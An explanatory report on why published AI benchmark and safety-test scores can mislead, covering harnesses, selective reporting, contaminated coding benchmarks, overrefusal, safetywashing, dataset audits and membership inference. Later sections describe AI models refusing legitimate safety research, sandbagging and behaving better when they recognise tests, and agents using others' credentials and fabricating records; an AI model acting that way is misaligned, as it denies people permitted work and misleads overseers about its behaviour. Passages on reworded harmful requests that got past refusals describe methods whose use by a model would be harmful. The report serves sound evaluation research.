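| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, harness with OpenAI's features | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
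| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored far higher in OpenAI's harness with reasoning switched off than it did in the standard harness at maximum effort. Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and OpenAI's to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. A customer who connects Astra to software without those features shouldn't expect a score near 99.9%.

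Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's announcement gave Astra 99.99%, which is close to its result with OpenAI's own features and far above its result on the standard harness. Many people, including TNW in its own coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. On that harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. TNW adds that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so a near-perfect result is not unique to Astra.

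An older case shows how hard it can be to tell why results differ. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which created the test, tried the released model the following April and measured about 10%, as BusinessGhana reported. But the model had changed by then. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, quoted by Candid.Technology, said the company had optimised the released version for cost and general usefulness. Epoch had also used an updated set of problems, and OpenAI may have given o3 more computing time in its own test. OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score close to Epoch's, but the higher figure got the attention. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) concludes that readers should examine benchmark scores closely.

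The change in the model probably explains part of the drop, because ARC Prize found a similar drop on different puzzles. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 did significantly worse on those puzzles than the December preview did.

Epoch AI was not a complete outsider either, because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many contributors did not know this. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. The funding did not stop Epoch from publishing a result that embarrassed its sponsor, but readers in December should have been told about it.

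### Publishing the best of many attempts

Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model, each of which would answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run, and tests each version on a different set of 400 questions. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 2.4 percentage points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the highest-scoring version will get about 64%. The company can truthfully publish that score, but it should expect 60% if it tests the same version on new questions.

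A rival with one equally good model has roughly a 5% chance of reaching 64% by luck. With ten versions, the chance that at least one reaches 64% is about 40%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test private versions of their models on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, without having to reveal the scores of versions they did not release. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. Over three months, Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten.

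Singh and colleagues secretly entered two copies of the same model on a leaderboard. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the ranking, replied that the difference between the two identical copies is ordinary noise because their margins of error overlap. That is correct, but a company that can pick the higher score benefits from the noise. Arena had a stronger objection to the estimated size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, and reported a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for twenty in another. Both can't be right, since more versions should give a larger gain. Arena pointed out that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions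 differ, which the researchers chose themselves.

Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error is about 6 points on Arena's scale. The top score among 50 equally good versions would on average be 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. A model with a 14-point lead wins about 52% of votes against its rival. If the winner then collected another 3,000 votes, the 14-point error would fall by half.

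Luck alone therefore gives only a small advantage to a model with many votes. Companies can gain more by testing versions that really differ. The winner is then better at attracting votes, and Arena thinks it is good that its site helps companies find their best model. That defence works only if the company releases the version that won. According to BusinessGhana, Meta admitted promoting Llama 4 with scores from a version that differed from the one it gave developers.

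Many of the people behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclosed this. But the programmer Simon Willison, who wasn't part of the study, also thought Arena had avoided the paper's central point that companies could try dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. Arena did agree that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the resulting score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. This rule would presumably have applied to Meta, which tested 27 versions, but not to Google, which tested ten.

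In the example, luck affected each of the ten versions independently, but versions of a real model tend to make the same mistakes, so choosing among them gains less. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates that 27 related versions give as much room for a lucky score as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. Outsiders know neither the similarity nor the number of versions, so they cannot work out how much to subtract from a published score. Yang and Chen instead calculate how many hidden versions a model's lead could withstand.

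They applied this to 394 cases where one model led the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed sets of questions. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if the company had tested only one version. Of the other three leads, one stopped being convincing once they assumed three hidden versions. Hidden selection therefore hardly matters for most neighbouring models on that leaderboard, because their leads were already too small to rank them reliably.

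### Leaked questions and broken tests

If a model was trained on the test questions, outsiders who repeat the test will get the same inflated score. To detect the inflation, they need new questions of equal difficulty. Researchers wrote such a set, GSM1k, to match GSM8k, a widely used collection of school arithmetic problems. Some researchers call a matching set written afterwards a retro-holdout. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models more likely to generate the text of the old problems also tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that memorization had raised their scores. The best models of the time lost little or nothing.

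Contamination has since become a problem for the best models as well, at least in programming. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs. The model writes a fix for each, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had examined 138 problems that o3 could not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned.

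OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

These two faults distort the score in opposite directions. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the set, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement. But a model that has memorized the answers can pass even the unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the software version that introduced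 it.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark with 731 public problems. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of those problems were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its AI-assisted review found 200 broken problems, and a separate review by software engineers found 249.

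If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. In others, the model may have guessed or remembered what an unfair test required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied the fixes from the projects' change histories.

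The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, repeated OpenAI's test of GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that CAIS reproduced OpenAI's numbers. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported its result accurately, but very little evidence about GPT-5.4's programming ability, because both runs included the same broken problems.

### When weak testing hides danger

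A company that wants to sell a model has a reason to test it in ways that raise its score. But a low score helps the company show that the model is not dangerous, and it can get one by making little effort to bring out the model's full ability. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argues that such weak elicitation is common.

Stein-Perlman's clearest example is RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On some of these tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6. But METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore 0.30, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman thinks it should have explained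 why.

Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyberattack tests with better tools, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks Meta's tests couldn't have shown that its model was safe, but does not think the model was dangerous. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

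Allowing several attempts can greatly raise a model's success rate. A model that solves a task 15% of the time will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts 80% of the time. Advertising the 80% figure would be misleading if the rival's model had only one attempt. In a danger test, however, 80% is the better measure of the danger, because a criminal who can tell whether an attack program works can ask for ten and keep one that does.

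Stein-Perlman says he deliberately picked bad examples because public information does not allow a systematic comparison. His examples therefore show that large errors happen, but not how large the typical error is. He also objects that OpenAI concluded o3 was below its danger threshold without explaining why, even though the model matched or beat human experts on three of OpenAI's four biological tests. Neither better elicitation nor repeating the tests would settle that dispute, because it is about what the scores mean for safety.

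Later system cards answer some of this criticism. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 disclosed the evidence behind its verdict on a dangerous ability. Anthropic also reported the highest score from any version of the model produced during training, which made refusals less likely to hide what the model could do. OpenAI counted high test scores against GPT-5.3-Codex when it treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk.

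These changes make the companies' reasoning easier to follow, but they do not show that the elicitation was good. To check that, outsiders would have to repeat the danger tests with better tools, but companies often keep the questions secret. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's Sol scored only about a third as high with the official harness as it did when its earlier reasoning was kept available. A company that ran a danger test with software that similarly discarded the model's reasoning could underestimate the danger just as badly.

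### Noise, new versions and new settings

OpenAI's own figures for Astra changed several times within about a day of the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's hardest problems went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told her that most scores vary by a few points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. That may well explain these changes. All the scores she lists for that test would fit a set of 41 problems. Each problem would then be worth 2.4 points, and the fall from 87.8% to 78% would mean four more wrong answers.

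Noise is a less convincing explanation for the changes in hallucination rates, which measure how often a model makes things up. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Because both rates moved together, OpenAI more likely changed how it ran or graded the test. Outsiders can't check this because the system card gives "barely any details" about the test, according to Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini quotes. For example, the card doesn't give the number of questions.

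Other changes came from the choice of settings. Sol's score on a cyberattack test rose from 5.5% to 11.5% because OpenAI had used a level of reasoning that it does not sell. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 98.6% in an early draft of the announcement to 99.99% in the published version. The lower figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, and the higher one is close to its result at high effort. OpenAI says it reports the best score at any effort level, so this was probably a small case of choosing the best of several attempts. Some changes instead favoured Anthropic, two of whose models gained between one and two points on a medical test.

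An outsider who gets a different score from the reported one should change the model version, the questions, the harness, and the number of attempts one at a time. Epoch AI adds the company that hosts the model to this list. If all of these match, running the test several times will show how much the score varies by chance. Only a difference clearly larger than that is evidence of a mistake or a false report.

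Outsiders often cannot repeat the reported tests. OpenAI never sold access to the December version of o3, so customers could not reproduce the result that made it famous. Thorough retesting is also expensive. ARC Prize's twelve results for Astra, which covered one model on one test, cost about $360,000 in total.

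## Whether safety tests measure the safety that is claimed

An outsider could rerun a developer's safety test and get the same score, but the score still might not support the claim that the model is safe. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the property its users say it measures. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) treats safety evaluations as experiments and asks what the researchers measured and what claims those measurements support.

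Developers have known for years that safety tests may not measure safety. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) warned that many test suites were poor indicators of a model's abilities or safety. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built.

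### Why a refusal rate is not enough

Tern, the invented pharmacy chatbot, refused 97 of 100 requests for ways around a prescription. A program that refused every message would get a perfect score on this test but be useless to a pharmacy, so Tern's maker also needs to test harmless requests. Suppose the maker compares three versions on 100 requests of each kind.

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
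|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 |
| Cautious | 97 | 70 |
| Balanced | 94 | 98 |

Judged on refusals alone, the balanced version looks worst. If customers send 10,000 requests and 1% are harmful, the cautious version answers 3 harmful requests and refuses 2,970 harmless ones, while the balanced version answers 6 and refuses 198. The cautious version is better only if one harmful answer does more damage than 924 needless refusals. That could be true of help with a biological weapon, but probably not of a tip for getting a prescription renewed early.

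A reader can't make this comparison unless the developer reports both how often the model helps with harmful requests (harmful compliance) and how often it refuses harmless ones (overrefusal). In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers seeking grants, Anthropic asks for both rates and for results broken down by severity.

On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that gives a model credit both for turning down harmful requests and for helping with harmless ones. Four of its five tests were already public, and the new one checks whether refusals withstand common tricks. A combined score prevents a developer from scoring well with a model that refuses everything, but it can hide which kind of error a model makes. On a simple average, a model that refuses every harmful request and answers 80% of harmless ones would tie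 with a model that gets 90% of each right, though a school and a software company might reasonably prefer different ones.

Refusing to answer can be harmful. If a customer tells Tern that she has just swallowed twenty tablets, Tern should direct her to emergency help. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic makes this argument about suicide and self-harm, where a model could score well on a refusal test by abandoning people in a crisis. For biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate work and withhold the details that would make an attack possible. A grader who records only "refused" or "answered" will miss these differences.

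### Blunt questions and short conversations

The results of refusal tests also depend on how the testers word the harmful requests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of such requests. They found many openly incriminating phrases, such as "without getting caught", and argue that even an unskilled criminal would rarely use them.

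AdvBench's 520 requests were also repetitive. By one measure of similarity, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school arithmetic problems. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse a near-copy of it, so the 520 requests provide much less evidence than 520 different ones would.

Golchin and Wetter then reworded the requests to remove the alarming language while keeping the harmful purpose and the relevant details. They tested ten models and counted an attempt as successful only if the reply was unsafe and practical. The average success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench and from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench. On a third set of requests, which they had not used when designing the procedure, it rose from 3.5% to 88.1%.

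One AI model reworded the requests and another graded the replies, so mistakes by either could have inflated these figures. The researchers also work for Labelbox, which sells data to AI developers and could benefit if public datasets looked inadequate. But even if a third of the apparent successes on AdvBench were grading errors, the rate would still be about 58%. The original scores were accurate for bluntly worded requests, but they do not support a claim that the models resist misuse. How far they overstate safety depends on how real attackers write.

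A model that reacts to alarming words can also refuse harmless requests. A mother might ask Tern how many paracetamol tablets would kill a toddler because she wants to know whether to lock the tablets away. A test containing only malicious requests would not reveal that Tern refuses her.

Short tests also miss harmful requests that a user spreads over several messages. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each question might look harmless on its own. Anthropic therefore has a second model play the user and respond to each answer, and fails the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

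Someone must then grade thousands of conversations, and developers increasingly use AI models for this. Business Standard reports that these graders can favour long answers or models from their own developer, and may pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. If 5% of Tern's answers were harmful and the grader missed 40% of them, the company would report that 3% were harmful. Anthropic recommends checking automated grades against human experts and publishing how often they agree.

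Its guidance on wellbeing tests suggests at least 100 different items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single questions. These samples are small for a product with many users. If Tern passed all 100 conversations, its true failure rate could be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Passing 1,000 would reduce that limit to 0.3%, which still allows 300 failures in every 100,000 conversations.

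### Safety scores that rise with ability

Developers can also choose which safety tests to report. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and notes that developers and researchers had used only 12 of them to evaluate leading models by March 2024. It reports results for 24 models on the same five benchmarks so that readers can compare them. Using the same benchmarks for every model prevents a developer from picking its best results, but the benchmarks may still measure something other than safety.

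A model that understands questions better may get a higher safety score without any additional safety work. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues checked for this by combining each model's results on standard ability tests into one capability score, then comparing how models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. If five models ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability and 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 for safety, the rank correlation would be 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, and they used the term safetywashing for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

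A safety property can matter even if it correlates strongly with capability. If a more capable version of Tern makes fewer dosing errors, customers are safer. But its maker should not credit the improvement to its safety team, or assume that the next version will also be less willing to help someone poison a relative. The same increase in ability could make that version's harmful answers more useful to the poisoner.

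Tests for dangerous abilities also have problems with construct validity. A model can pass a written biology exam without being able to help an amateur through the physical work of making a biological weapon. Epoch AI examined companies' biological tests and concluded that they did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop these weapons. It still considered Anthropic largely justified in activating stronger protections, because the danger remained plausible after the tests. A developer could therefore reasonably treat a weak test as a reason for caution, but the same test would be poor evidence that its model is harmless.

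### What good behaviour reveals about training

A developer may claim that thorough training made its model behave well. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, examined whether outsiders could confirm such a claim from behaviour alone. They used light, medium and heavy recipes to train three copies of a public model on texts about decisions that benefit people, nature and AI systems together.

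They then gave the original model and the three trained copies decisions in which one option did irreversible harm for a short-term gain. They tested six levels of pressure, including instructions to consider only one business target and a threat to decommission the model. Averaged over the six levels, the original chose the harmful option about 25% of the time, and the trained copies chose it between 0.4% and 8.6% of the time.

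The test clearly separated the original from the trained copies, but the lightly trained copy did best and the heavily trained one worst. Using the scores to measure training effort would therefore rank the copies in reverse order. Two other measures that Northen and Wang tried also failed to recover the correct order.

Three copies of one model are weak evidence that heavier training makes behaviour worse. If the recipe made no difference, a complete reversal would still occur by chance one time in six. The researchers found the same order in several variations of the test, but always with the same three copies. The recipes also differed in more than one respect, so "heavier" does not refer to a single quantity. Running the medium copy at higher numerical precision reduced its harmful choices at the highest pressure from 4 of 22 to 1 of 22. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion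 that one cannot tell from a good score how much training produced it.

Northen and Wang also instructed the models to talk warmly about sustainability while basing their decisions on the business figures. The original model's rate of harmful choices rose from 25% to 97%, but the lightly trained copy's rose only from 0.4% to 6.8%. Testers who cannot inspect a model could therefore repeat a test under hostile instructions to see whether its good behaviour depends on a friendly prompt. This may not work for the best current models, because in a survey of 21 models, the top group made so few harmful choices that the test could not distinguish trained-in behaviour from behaviour that merely followed a prompt.

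### Models that recognise a test

A test with a realistic question and a careful grader can still give misleading results if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that this can distort two kinds of test. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model might deliberately do badly (known as sandbagging) because a high score could lead to retraining or withdrawal. In a test of behaviour, it might act more honestly or cooperatively than it would with customers.

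Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of ordinary tasks but in only 0.1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the developer will measure a rate of 0.28%, little more than a quarter of the rate in ordinary tasks. If the next version recognises 98% of the tests, the measured rate will fall to about 0.12%, although customers will be no safer.

In an outside review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) thought the model's awareness that it was being tested might have weakened the company's assessment of its behaviour. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that more remained undetected. Although METR objected to the strength of part of the evidence, in a later version of the review it still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not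 negligible.

Anthropic has since acknowledged this limitation in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which has a section on the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company considers its methods for measuring that awareness imperfect. Researchers can look for remarks about a test in a model's written reasoning, but a model could stop making them and still recognise the test. Fewer such remarks are therefore weak evidence that a test has become more realistic.

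Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on records of real work inside the company. It also uses evidence other than behavioural tests, including its experience with earlier models and with training processes it designed to produce bad behaviour. This evidence would still have some value if a model hid its behaviour during tests.

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes simulations of a model working inside an AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged these simulations less test-like than ones from an older tool 74% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The simulations had therefore improved, but they may still have been easy to recognise as tests. The institute found no sabotage by four models, all now superseded. Two of them, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, often refused to take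 part in safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning. A test that counted only sabotage would have given both models a perfect score, even though a laboratory might get little safety work out of them.

Models that show evaluation awareness can look less safe in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI found this surprising and thinks it is partly explained by what a model believes the test is measuring. For example, a model that assumes it is supposed to finish a task no matter what might ignore a warning that it would obey in a customer's system.

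In the same study, models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores were more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often any one of them would misbehave. Test scores may support a claim that a model is safer than its predecessor even when they don't support a specific rate, such as a claim that it ignores 1% of warnings.

OpenAI supplements fixed tests by monitoring real use and by having different models continue the same real conversations, with personal details removed. Monitoring avoids artificial scenarios, but it may miss rare failures and makes it hard to compare models that do different work. OpenAI also uses AI agents to search for ways to make a model misbehave. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. This kind of search can prove that a failure is possible, but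 not how often it happens in ordinary use, because the agents keep changing the situation until something goes wrong.

### Whether models follow their published specifications

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish specifications of how their models should behave, called the Model Spec and Claude's Constitution, respectively. A parent could read one to learn how a chatbot is supposed to treat children, but would need other evidence to know whether it actually treats them that way.

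*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan's proposal from the research organisation GovAI, proposes that developers supply that evidence. For every behaviour in a spec, the developer would publish a test result or explain why it had none. After release, it would report regularly on how well the model followed the spec, describing each serious violation and what the developer changed in response. It would also disclose internal procedures, such as which employee is responsible and what would lead it to withdraw a model.

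Chan's example of a missing test comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. Under OpenAI's spec, a model should stay within an agreed scope and pause for clarification or approval when appropriate. The card discusses isolated work environments and the avoidance of destructive actions, but includes no clear test of whether the model pauses. Procedures can also have gaps. xAI's August 2025 safety framework described no protection against unauthorised changes to Grok's standing instructions, although such a change had led the chatbot to make antisemitic comments the month before.

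OpenAI has moved partly in this direction. According to its account of alignment testing, the system cards for GPT-6.2 include tests for violations of Model Spec principles. Neither that account nor Chan's proposal gives adherence rates.

If a developer reported that its chatbot followed the spec in 98% of a million conversations, the other 20,000 might contain only overconfident answers, or a few might contain sexual content involving minors, which OpenAI's spec prohibits absolutely. Chan therefore wants separate results for each behaviour, but points out that even the difference between 95% and 98% might mean little. One developer may have asked harder questions, and some behaviours are harder to train or grade. For example, testers can check for prohibited content far more easily than they can judge whether a model balanced honesty and tact well.

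Full adherence to a spec would not show that a model is safe, because the spec is unlikely to mention anything the developer would be embarrassed to admit, such as a hidden loyalty to the company. Reporting adherence could also make specs worse, because a developer that expects to publish its model's failures has a reason to replace "pause for approval before deleting files" with "act with appropriate care", or to leave the requirement out until the model can meet it.

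## Checking training data and openness labels against what is in the model

Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with its published specification by talking to it, but they usually can't see its training data unless the dataset is public. In 2023 researchers checked the licences of more than 1,800 public datasets and the contents of one very large image collection, and found serious errors in both.

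### Datasets that anyone can inspect

Developers often train on data that somebody else collected, and rely on labels to know who may use it. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 text datasets back to their creators. Developers use such datasets for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The auditors compared the creators' licences with the labels on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code. The platforms gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The auditors reduced that share to 30% by searching papers and code repositories.

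They also reported that the platforms' labels were too permissive for 16% to 29% of the datasets, but those figures include blank labels on datasets whose creators had restricted their use. The detailed results for Hugging Face show more clearly how often a label itself was wrong. Hugging Face marked 462 datasets as available for commercial use. The auditors agreed about 176 of them, found no licence for 164, and found that the creators of the other 122 allowed only non-commercial or academic use. A company that trusted one of these labels had about a one in four chance of breaking the creator's terms. The risk may have been lower, because the auditors treated OpenAI's ban on using its models' output to build competing models as a non-commercial licence. Lawyers dispute whether that ban binds people who got the output from someone else.

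Mahari and colleagues think many contributors mistook the licence for a project's code for a licence to its data. A developer that says it used only commercially licensed data may therefore be repeating someone else's mistake in good faith. The auditors published their own labels in a searchable tool, and the platforms may have improved theirs since 2023.

Developers trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on LAION-5B, a public index of 5.8 billion links to captioned images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to child sexual abuse material in the index. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. Until then, according to Fortune (2023), researchers had thought that image generators produced such material only by combining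 what they had learned from adult pornography and from harmless photographs of children.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers checked the images without ever looking at them, mainly by using software that compares each image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse material.

LAION, the nonprofit behind the index, withdrew it at once and released a cleaned version the following August. LAION (2024) reports that it compared the index with 16.2 million fingerprints, mostly from two child-protection organisations, and removed 2,236 links. It calls this number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But the upper bound applies only to material on the fingerprint lists, and only 1,714 of the 3,114 fingerprints that Stanford supplied matched anything in LAION's records.

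LAION had filtered the index for abuse material before its first release and had publicly described how. The description was accurate, but the filters missed some of the material. Cleaning the index did not change the models already trained on the old version. Stanford could find the problem, and LAION could fix it, because the index was public. A company with a private collection of the same size might have the same problem, and no outsider could discover it.

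### How membership inference works

A novelist who suspects that a company trained a chatbot on her book can't search the company's private data. She could try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to test whether a particular text was in its training data.

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens that came next in the training text, so a model tends to give higher probabilities to text it was trained on. The tester runs passages from the novel through the model and records the probability it gives to each correct token. A high average doesn't by itself show that the model was trained on the novel, because any model would give high probabilities to a book full of stock phrases. The tester therefore repeats the measurement on passages that the model cannot have been trained on but that otherwise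 resemble the novel, such as chapters the novelist cut and never published. If the typical probability is 12% for the published chapters and 9% for the cut ones, and the chapters really are alike, the most likely explanation is that the model was trained on the published ones.

Researchers often failed to make the two groups alike. One popular test set, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 as seen text and pages on events from 2023 onwards as unseen text. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) told these groups apart without using a language model. A simple program that looked only at which words appeared on a page identified 94.7% of the seen pages while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones. At the same error rate, the best published membership test identified 43.2%, fewer than the 52.3% identified by checking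 whether a page mentioned a date in 2023 or later.

Das and colleagues beat the published results on all eight test sets they examined, including some whose makers had tried to remove such differences. One set compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March. GPT-4 came out in mid-March, and the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain its name or a phrase linked to a conference deadline that month. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) also found strong differences in all six sets they checked.

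These results show that the test sets were bad, but not whether membership tests were detecting training data or something else. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) examined this by running Min-K%, a well-known membership test, on two sets of Wikipedia text that the model had not trained on, one older and one from after 2023. Min-K% still separated the two sets, so it was detecting the period the text came from.

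### What the tests can achieve now

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a much fairer test from OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They matched seen and unseen text on wording and, where possible, on quality and date, and discarded any unseen text that shared 20% or more of its 13-token sequences with the training data. On this test, a program that looked only at the words did no better than guessing.

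The usual score for such tests, called AUC, is the chance that the test ranks a random piece of seen text above a random piece of unseen text. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Shi and colleagues tried 18 methods, and the best two averaged 0.68. One of these two, among the simplest methods tried, did far better on curated mathematics problems than on the web pages, academic papers and code from the first stage of training, where it averaged 0.59. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the seen and unseen text, some methods' scores changed by as much as 0.42, enough to make a useless test look excellent.

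A score of 0.68 is too low to support an accusation based on one passage. If the results for text inside and outside the training data follow bell curves of equal width, a tester who accepts one false accusation per 100 passages outside the training data will detect only about 5% of the passages in it.

More intensive methods have helped surprisingly little. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) used one of the strongest known methods, which trains many extra models to compare how they behave with and without a given text in their training data. The method worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons. A model is often trained on each text only once among an enormous number of others, so any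 single text leaves little trace. Much "unseen" text also overlaps with text in the training data.

The novelist can test many passages together, though, which is called dataset inference. Under the same assumptions, and if the passages are independent, the averages of 100 seen and 100 unseen passages would differ by nearly five standard errors, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But averaging makes any other difference between the two groups stand out just as much, so the comparison text has to match even more closely. Few authors keep suitable unpublished text. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes that a neutral party generate text in the author's style and correct for the differences between generated and natural writing. This may help, but the result depends on how good the imitation and the correction are.

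Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that even a close match between a text and a model's output would not be enough. Suppose a novelist accuses a company of training a model on her book. To show that her accusation is unlikely to be false, she would need to know how the same model would behave if the company had left out her book, and retraining it to find out is too expensive. Comparing the published chapters with chapters she cut before publication doesn't solve this. Reviewers quote published novels and fans summarise them, so a model could predict the published chapters better even if the company never copied the book.

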